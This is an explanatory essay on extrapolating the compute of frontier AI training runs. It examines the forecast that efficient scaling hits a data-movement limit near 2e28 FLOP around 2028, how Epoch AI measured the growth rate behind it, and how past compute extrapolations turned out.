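# Extrapolating training compute to date the limits of AI scaling: the estimate for about 2028

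## The forecast and what it rests on

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and for the largest models it has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (November 2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that three-month training runs start to waste hardware above about 10^28 operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil worked, had estimated that the largest runs grow about 4.2× a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit in about three years, so the paper's abstract refers to "fundamental barriers to scaling in three years". Three years from November 2024 is the end of 2027, so the forecast is for about 2028.

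The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of the kind of number that computers use for approximate arithmetic. The notation 2e28 FLOP means 2 × 10^28 of them. That figure is also the authors' best guess for the limit, though the abstract gives the rounder figure of 10^28.

On their account, training is still possible at 2e28 FLOP, but chips begin to spend so much time waiting for data, from their own memory or from other chips, that a bigger cluster no longer allows a proportionally bigger run. They draw the line where utilization, the share of the chips' possible arithmetic that a run achieves, falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain on its own. They call this the "utilization cliff", or efficiency limit. Their "latency wall", or latency limit, is about a thousand times higher, at 2e31 FLOP. At that size, the unavoidable delays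 in a run add up to more than three months, and adding chips can't shorten them. They expected runs to reach that size in about seven years.

Both figures come from theory. Testing them directly would take millions of chips, so the authors wrote a simulator. It searches through the ways of dividing a training run across a cluster, keeps the fastest, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish the run in time.

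### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large formula for predicting text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers contain numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. During training, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model and compares each predicted token with the one that actually followed. It then works backwards through the layers to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and starts the next batch.

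One such round is a gradient step. The steps must run one after another, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later. Training therefore took between about 470,000 and 930,000 consecutive steps.

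The arithmetic is easy to count, at least roughly. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The way back needs two matrix multiplications for each one on the way forward, so it costs another four operations. This gives the approximation that nearly everyone in the field uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Some newer models activate only part of their parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only the active ones, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The formula leaves a few things out. The largest omission for Beam was the core of the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which came to about 2% of the total.

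Most of the chips that do this work are GPUs, processors that carry out many multiplications at once, and a large run uses thousands of them. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs to train Llama 3 405B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each server held eight GPUs joined by fast links, and a network of 400 gigabits per second connected the servers. In the configurations that Meta reports, each batch held 16 million tokens, and each GPU delivered about 380 to 430 trillion operations a second, or 38% to 43% of its rated maximum.

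That percentage is the utilization, known technically as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). It equals the tokens processed per second times the operations each token requires, divided by the hardware's peak rate (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026). Only arithmetic that the model needs counts, so utilization drops when data arrives too slowly from memory, even though monitoring software may still show the chip as busy.

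Utilization well under half is still normal. Pretraining of the Beam model settled at 21% on a newer Nvidia chip, or 18% including the slow warm-ups after restarts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the best utilization anyone could reach for a training run of a given size, on simulated chips that never fail. The efficiency limit is the size at which this best case begins to drop, so low utilization in an actual run doesn't show that the run has passed the limit.

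The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16,000 chips running for about two months, the length of the Llama run, perform roughly 3e25 FLOP. Reaching 2e28 FLOP in three months would take about six million of the same chips at the same utilization.

### The Chinchilla rule

A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The model size and amount of text in a run of 2e28 FLOP would depend on how the developer divided the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take the division from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find which combination of model size and training text gives the best text prediction for a given amount of compute.

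Earlier work had recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which means that each should grow as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.50. Their three analyses gave exponents for model size between 0.46 and 0.50. They then tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-like questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

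As a working rule, the finding is 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the formula for training compute becomes 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 times the square of the parameter count. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2e20 FLOP. A model with 2 billion parameters needs twice as many tokens and four times as much compute, or 4.8e20 FLOP.

The same arithmetic, solved for model size, gives about 13 trillion parameters for 2e28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article in plainer language, gives around 15 trillion. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, which matters to the forecast because it ties the length of a run to its size. A hundred times more compute means ten times more tokens and, unless the batches also grow, ten times more steps to fit into the same three months.

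Applying the rule at that scale is an extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues list a model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 216 trillion tokens with 1.3e28 FLOP, which is over 20,000 times the compute of Chinchilla. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, and saw signs that their fit might still overstate the best model size. Their finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion has held up reasonably well since. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have found the same, though one of them found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

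Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. Many train smaller models on well over 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If anything, this would make the forecast limit arrive sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that, at the same compute and batch size, a smaller model has less to divide among chips and needs more steps in sequence.

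### Why larger runs need larger clusters

The three main ways to put more compute into a training run are to run it longer, use more chips, or use faster chips, and developers have done all three. The original Transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, according to Epoch AI's companion article.

Epoch AI has also measured how much each factor contributes to the growth in training compute. For the largest models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the duration of training runs 1.53× and the speed of the hardware 1.41×. These multiply to about 3.6×, less than the growth Epoch AI measures directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the three. Utilization contributed little, improving by perhaps 1.1× a year in a sample of only 22 models.

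Training duration will reach its limit before the other sources of compute growth. A run's chips and methods become outdated while it is under way, and developers don't want to release a model that is already out of date, so runs rarely exceed six months. Epoch AI separately estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the largest language models to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years.

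Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a three-month training run throughout. This assumption matters because the limit in their formula rises with the square of the time allowed, so a six-month run could be about four times larger before efficiency suffered, other things equal. With duration fixed, compute can grow only through faster chips or more of them. If chips get 1.41× faster each year, growth of 4.2× a year requires about three times as many chips each year. Using more chips in one run means moving more data between them every second, and this data movement is what limits efficiency.

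### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody in the paper lays the forecast out formally, but it needs five premises.

1. The largest training run has a known size, about 5e25 FLOP in 2024.
2. The largest run grows at a steady rate, about 4.2× a year.
3. Training stops being efficient above a certain size, about 2e28 FLOP.
4. That size stays where it is while the runs grow towards it.
5. Nothing else slows the growth first.

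One can therefore calculate when the largest training run will reach the efficiency limit. After that, growth at the old pace wastes hardware.

The authors' caveats mostly concern how large the limit is and whether it will change. Their formula depends on the square of most of its inputs, and on the fourth power of one, so modest errors in the inputs become larger errors in the result. They claim to place the limit only "within an order of magnitude or two". Across three generations of Nvidia hardware, their simulations gave limits from 2e27 to 2e29 FLOP.

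The limit could change, because the estimate is for "most current technology" and the companion article describes a "business-as-usual scenario". Better connections between chips might raise the limit by up to two orders of magnitude. If developers can enlarge their batches much faster than the paper assumes, it could go as high as 3e33 FLOP, though the paper calls this "rather optimistic". Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise it. The abstract gives the caveat about batches and model shape right after the forecast, so a reader who quotes only the three years leaves out a stated condition.

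The three-year estimate is conditional on "recent rates of growth" continuing and is not a forecast that they will. Epoch AI had gone slightly further in May 2024. It expected training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year in the near future, absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs.

The paper states its starting point without a hedge, although it is also an estimate. At the time, Epoch AI estimated 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5e25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. By September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP.

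The 2028 date also depends on the assumption that nothing else stops the growth in training compute before it reaches the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not defend this assumption, and their main purpose does not require it, because the limit on efficient training is the same size whether or not anyone can afford to reach it. They discuss money only for runs beyond the limit, and estimate that 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. When Epoch AI published its growth estimate in May 2024, it was already investigating four things that might slow the trend: scarce data, investors' willingness to pay, electricity for data centres and the supply of chips.

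## How the growth rate was measured

The forecast's growth rate comes from a May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. The analysis used compute estimates for 333 models released since 2010 and produced growth rates from about 3× to more than 9× a year, depending on which models one counts and from what date. The 2028 estimate uses 4.2×, the rate for the largest models after about 2018, which is a reasonable choice among several.

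### Estimating the compute of one model

Few developers now publish the training compute of their best models, so most recent figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, explains how to make them. The preferred method is to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. For the original Transformer, multiplying 25,000 tokens per batch by 300,000 batches and about 9e8 operations per token gives 7e18 FLOP.

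If the developer has described only its hardware, the estimate starts from chip-days. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent on many. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming that OpenAI used that format and reached 30% utilization, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP. Either assumption could be wrong, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations.

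For some models, neither kind of information is available. One can then estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

Each entry in the database has a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% confidence. GPT-4 is one of the most important points on the graph, but its estimate is labeled "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Taken literally, the label means a 90% range of about 7e23 to 6e26 FLOP.

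Errors in the compute estimates affect the growth rate little if some are too high and others too low, with no pattern, because they largely cancel when one fits a line through many models. An error that grew over time would bias the growth rate. Suppose the estimates were right for models from 2018 but gradually became too high, until those for 2024 were double the true values. Measured growth of 4.2× a year would then really be about 3.7×. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, which is hard to check for models whose developers disclose almost nothing.

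The database also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so switching to a lower-precision format shows up as growth in compute.

### From a list of models to a rate

In 2024, the main dataset included only notable models, meaning those with more than 1,000 citations, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use in a product. Epoch AI then defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. A model stays in the sample after larger ones overtake it, so the sample includes the leading models from each period.

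If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm plotted against the date forms a straight line. The slope of the fitted line gives the growth rate, and a slope of 0.62 orders of magnitude a year means growth of 4.2× a year. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI drew 1,000 random samples from its own list of models, with some models repeated and others left out, and fitted a line to each sample. The interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting slopes.

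| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models after the slowdown, without AlphaGo | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Frontier models after the slowdown, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Leading language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

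(Epoch AI's own summary labels the last interval 80%, although the main text gives the same numbers as a 90% interval.)

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the resampling treats every model as independent evidence. Epoch AI's later list of notable models includes Google's PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, all at about 2.5e24 FLOP. The last two are PaLM with some further training, so the three entries mostly reflect a single training run. More importantly, the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the choice of models, dates and shape of the line.

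### How the choices move the result

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the start date. Training compute for frontier models grew 6.9× a year from 2010 until June 2020 and more slowly since, and the 5.3× rate is an average over both periods. The recent rate is more relevant for extrapolating from 2024, but a shorter period has fewer models from which to estimate it. For all notable models since February 2022, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×, which is too wide to be very useful.

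The outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs published in 2017 that played the board game Go. Epoch AI estimated at the time that both used more than 1e23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. It left them out because most of that compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them makes later growth look slower, because two very high points near the start of the recent period raise that end of the trend line.

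Earlier estimates of the growth rate differed widely. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compared two of them. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or more than 11× a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of over two years for 2018 to 2020, or less than 1.5× a year, and noted that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero came at the end of the first study's data and just before the second's. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend where they saw two.

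The effect of AlphaGo also depends on the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI's 3.3× comes from a line that changes slope in 2018 without a jump. If the line can also jump at that point, growth afterwards is 4.4× with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8× without them. When AlphaGo is included, the line with a jump fits better by Epoch AI's main statistical score. The 3.3× therefore depends on both including the outliers and using the shape that fits worse, so I would give it less weight than the other rates in the table.

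The measured growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined, though it barely changes with the number of models counted. With anything from the top five to the top twenty, growth since 2010 stays between 5.15× and 5.44×. In 2022, however, the same group had used a different definition, which picked out models well above the average compute of their time (0.76 standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window). Applied to the 2024 data, the old definition gives 3.7× for the same years in which the top ten gives 5.3×. Sevilla and colleagues had first chosen these large-scale models by intuition, then found a threshold that matched. They warned that the slow growth they saw among these models, a doubling roughly every ten months, might be noise.

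Restricting the sample to language models raises the rate. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, but they started far below the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and growth among the ten largest of them fell to 5.0× a year.

### What the comparison of curves could settle

Epoch AI compared four shapes: a straight line, a line with a bend, a line with a bend and a jump, and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. The main test was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. In a second test, cross-validation, Epoch AI fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the models and measured how far off its predictions were for the rest.

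For frontier models without AlphaGo, the straight line scored 222, the bend 202, the jump 203 and the hyperbolic curve 262. The bend also beat the straight line in every resampled dataset. This is strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed sometime between late 2016 and mid-2019. In 2023, Andrew Lohn had found a similar slowdown with a stricter definition of the frontier, but he used Epoch AI's data, so his analysis was only partly an independent check.

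How much growth slowed is less certain. The bend and the jump have almost the same score, yet one gives 4.2× a year and the other 4.8×. In cross-validation, the bend hardly improved on the straight line, with an average squared error of 0.51 against 0.53. Epoch AI warned that the rates and the date of the slowdown were not robust, and recommended 4–5× a year as a summary.

Epoch AI also could not rule out an acceleration, at least among notable models in general. For these models, the straight line had the best BIC score, but a line with a bend did better in 42% of the resampled datasets. The line with a bend put recent growth at 5.6× a year, and the upper end of its interval was above 100,000×. That upper end is implausible. It probably arises because the bend fell so late in some resampled datasets that only a few models, close together in time, determined the slope after it.

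### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's newer analysis of notable models, which covers 428 models up to September 2025, found slightly faster growth. The headline figure is still 4.4× a year, but the underlying regression gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3–5.2×. Part of the rise from 4.1× may come from how models are selected. Under the current criteria, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a paper needs 5,000 citations instead of 1,000, and a model can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater. Including recent models because they were expensive to train will tend to steepen the trend.

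The same list has much lower values for the AlphaGo systems, 6.5e20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4e20 for AlphaGo Master. Both are below the value for GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016. If these values are right, the two programs were never outliers, and there is no need to debate whether to exclude them.

To measure growth at the frontier, Epoch AI now tracks the five largest language models instead of the ten largest models of any kind. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4–6×. The comparable figure in May 2024 was already 5.0×, so the current figure doesn't show that growth has sped up since the forecast. The interval has narrowed, and 4.2× now lies near its lower end.

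The new estimate may not cover much of 2026. The dashboard gives the increase since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, that would take 5.7 years, which brings the trend only to late 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would have made the increase about 50,000-fold.

### A rate made of several parts

On a logarithmic scale, the contributions to growth in training compute can be added together. Since 2018, more chips have accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer training runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the three factors together for models with data on all of them. The product grew 4.3× a year, against 4.2× for compute measured directly. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounted for a larger share of the growth, at 48%.

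Longer training runs account for less of the growth in more recent data. Epoch AI found that training time for 38 leading language models since 2020 grew 1.4× a year, compared with 1.53× in the earlier analysis. If compute grew 5× a year over the same period, longer runs accounted for about a fifth of the growth, and more and faster chips together contributed 3.6× a year.

The growth in compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in the computing performance that a dollar buys. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0–3.1×. The Epoch AI dashboard now shows training costs rising 3.5× a year, while performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is 5.2× a year,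 close to the measured growth in compute, so most of the trend comes from rising spending.

The growth of training compute has several parts, each of which can stop for its own reasons. This makes it a weaker basis for extrapolation than a single steady process such as radioactive decay, which continues at the same rate because the same mechanism operates at every moment. Training runs, for example, can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If their length stopped increasing now and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.2× to about 2.7× on the older figures, or from 5× to 3.6× on the newer ones.

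Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown around 2018 is that early deep learning experiments used little of the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. On this account, growth slowed beyond about 1e22 FLOP because developers needed large dedicated clusters. Growth in language models' training compute also slowed in 2020, once they had caught up with other models. Extrapolating from the years before either slowdown would have overestimated growth in the years after it.

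However, total compute could grow more steadily than its parts, because developers care about the total and can rely more on other sources of growth when one runs out. As Epoch AI points out, a company that can't lengthen its runs can build clusters faster or spread a run over several of them. Spending is also still rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's 3×, although these figures include the cost of serving users as well as training.

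But such substitution requires chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If the computing power behind the largest run grows 3.6× a year, its share of the new supply rises by over 40% a year. That share starts small, so this can continue for a while, but eventually the supply of chips has to grow faster or the runs have to grow more slowly. Epoch AI has likewise argued that for frontier development as a whole to keep scaling, the build-out of computing power would need to accelerate, even though capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

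## How extrapolations of training compute have turned out

Forecasters have been extrapolating the compute of the largest training runs since at least 2018, so the method has a record. The 2028 date depends on growth of about 4.2× a year continuing for roughly four years after Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Over similar spans, one earlier extrapolation overshot by a factor of more than 200, while another came within about a factor of two. The current extrapolation was on track until mid-2025. Since then, developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether it still is.

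### OpenAI's trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero.

Like Epoch AI later, OpenAI counted operations where it could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware and training time, usually assuming 33% utilization. It used both methods for AlexNet and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.6e19 FLOP.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold growth it reported.

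OpenAI argued that growth could continue for several more years if there was an economic incentive, but it didn't say when the trend would end. The hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so there seemed to be plenty of room to spend more. OpenAI also warned that past trends can't show how long a trend will last.

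The "AI and Compute" trend stopped almost at once. Alex Lyzhov's 2021 note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied around ten. His comparison relies on OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which is over 200 times higher than Epoch AI's current value. But the data show a slowdown even without that model. OpenAI's figure for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, is 79 petaflop/s-days, which implies growth of about 11× a year since AlexNet. Between GNMT and GPT-3 in 2020, growth was only about 3× a year. These two rates are rough because the GNMT figure includes a guessed factor of about 32 for extra training data, but Epoch AI's fits to many more models also show a slowdown around 2018.

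The error grew quickly. For the end of 2021, the trend predicted a training run of about 9e25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which appeared two years later. By then the trend's prediction was about 1.2e28 FLOP, about 240 times that estimate. The trend would have crossed 2e28 FLOP, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's efficiency limit, in early 2024, months before they published their paper.

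OpenAI's account of the period suggests why the pace couldn't last. Most of the large results used one to eight GPUs from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Much of the growth came from researchers learning to use existing hardware, which they could do only once. OpenAI also describes an early version of the problem behind the 2028 forecast. Between 2014 and 2016, splitting the data among more chips brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of larger runs. Then much larger batches, faster connections and other methods raised the limit, at least for some applications.

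### What the trend would have cost

Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the cost of such growth in detail in *AI and Compute*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

Lohn and Musser started from the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 for one petaflop/s-day at full speed. GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million on that basis, although they thought $4.6 million more realistic. They then calculated what a training run would cost at each date if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. At the end of 2021 it would cost over $450 million. In May 2023 it would pass the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would exceed the annual output of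 the United States. They concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

Cheaper computing hardly changed this result. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, the crossing moved by five months, to November 2026, and if the doubling took two years, it moved to May 2027. The trend would reach the limit of chip supply at about the same time. By December 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Even a tenfold error in the number of chips shifted that date by only a year, because the extrapolated compute grew more than tenfold a year.

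They were right that the trend couldn't continue, and right to suspect that it had already ended. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while the trend would have put it at 20,000. Nvidia had projected 42,000 for a model with a trillion parameters, which would have been a year behind the trend if it had come out in October 2021. Growth had slowed around 2018, eight years before the cost would have passed US output. The date when a trend becomes unaffordable is the latest it can end, and it may end much sooner. The same caution applies to the 2028 forecast, which also estimates when a trend will reach a ceiling.

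Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected later progress to rely far more on better algorithms, better hardware and specialised applications than on huge increases in compute. They also called traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could divide a model like GPT-3 among many more chips. The largest example at the time, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 4,480 GPUs. Within three years, Meta was training Llama 3 on up to 16,000.

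Growth in training compute had slowed but was still fast. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 170-fold in three and a half years, or 4.3× a year. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later analysis, reported that compute was growing more slowly at the start of the decade and that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

Falling prices matter more at that slower pace. Lohn and Musser estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs a year and cost over $2 billion. At the chip speed they assumed, that is about 4.3e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used slightly more compute than that and cost around $500 million to train.

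### From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

The best result for the method comes from a 2024 analysis in which Epoch AI checked its growth rates against the largest models of the time. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which was released in late May 2020 and used about 3e23 FLOP, and projected training compute at 4× and 5× a year to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models from before GPT-3, it had also found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. The table adds projections at those two rates.

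| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× (notable models before GPT-3) | 8e24 | 2e25 |
| 4× | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| 5× | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| 6.9× (frontier models before GPT-3) | 7e25 | 3e26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual run | 2e25 | 5e25 |

The middle rates do well partly because Epoch AI fitted them to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the outer two rates. Extrapolations from those two to December 2023 differ by a factor of about 15, with the true value between them. The rate for frontier models, which seems the natural choice for forecasting the largest run, overshot by a factor of five.

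The slowest available trend would have given a worse estimate. Sevilla and colleagues tentatively reported that training compute for the largest models doubled every ten months. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives about 6e24 FLOP in December 2023, which is too low by a factor of nine.

Still, steady growth of 4× to 5× a year describes those three and a half years well, and it appears within individual companies too. Up to May 2024, the compute of the top models grew about 5× a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7× at Meta, although the 90% interval for OpenAI was 3× to 10×.

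In 2024, a writer on an online forum gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs would slow significantly right after GPT-5 because of limits on electricity supply. The writer assumed that GPT-5 would use ten times as many GPUs as GPT-4, perhaps 250,000. Another tenfold increase would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which didn't exist and would take years to build. The writer later said the claim was probably wrong, since developers seemed able to spread a training run over several sites.

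The forecast started from a jump in compute that it expected from GPT-5, and that jump did not happen. But data centres of the required size followed within about two years. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed one of about 1.1 gigawatts, which Amazon built for Anthropic.

### The models of 2025

The growth rate behind the 2028 forecast, 4.2× a year, can be tested by extending it from Gemini Ultra. Training compute would then reach about 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 and about 4e27 FLOP in December 2026. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models from the first half of that period that might have set a record.

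| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated FLOP | 4.2× line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 2.7e26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | 2.7e26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 3.8e26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 4.9e26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 5.5e26 |

Grok 4 is almost exactly on the line, and Grok 3 was above it. The forecast is about the largest training run in the world, so this counts as a success, even though every other model in the table is well below the line.

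However, the extrapolation's success depends on a single company. Without xAI, the largest run in the table is Claude Opus 4, whose estimated compute is well under half of what the trend line predicts. That estimate is speculative, with a plausible range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. If the central value is right, the record outside xAI grew only about 2.2× a year after Gemini Ultra. Grok 4's close match to the line is also partly luck. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reported in late 2025 that some people credited xAI with a run of 1e27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 1e26.

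The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Epoch AI seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that will underestimate the compute of any model that performs poorly for its size, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out. Other evidence also suggests a higher figure. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the run needed more compute than one cluster could supply and the team was aiming for another tenfold jump. Ten times GPT-4 would be about 2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also says GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would be hard to explain if it had used an eighth of Grok 4's compute. At 2e26, GPT-4.5 would still be a little below the line.

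### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI scaled up training compute by around 100× with each whole-numbered generation. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI has no exact figure for GPT-5's training compute but thinks the model very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training by training models to reason at length before answering. This work relies heavily on reinforcement learning,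 in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

At that point, tripling the compute for post-training was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, and far cheaper. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model pretrained for $20 million could perform equally well after the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

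This explains how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5. OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, or kept post-training a smaller one until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time for either. Large-scale post-training requires many experiments, which run slowly on large models, and problems and data that take months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

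OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. That could have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and serving users. Sustaining a 100-fold jump in training compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You called unrealistic. A jump every three years might be feasible, and would require capacity to grow about fivefold each year.

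GPT-5 shows that a leading developer can release its main model well below the trend when another use of compute is more useful. It doesn't show that larger runs had stopped being useful. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which over two and a half years is growth of at most about 1.6× a year. The largest runs had grown much faster, but the largest models were no longer always the best. Lohn, who had estimated the cost of the old trend in 2022, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" with Grok.

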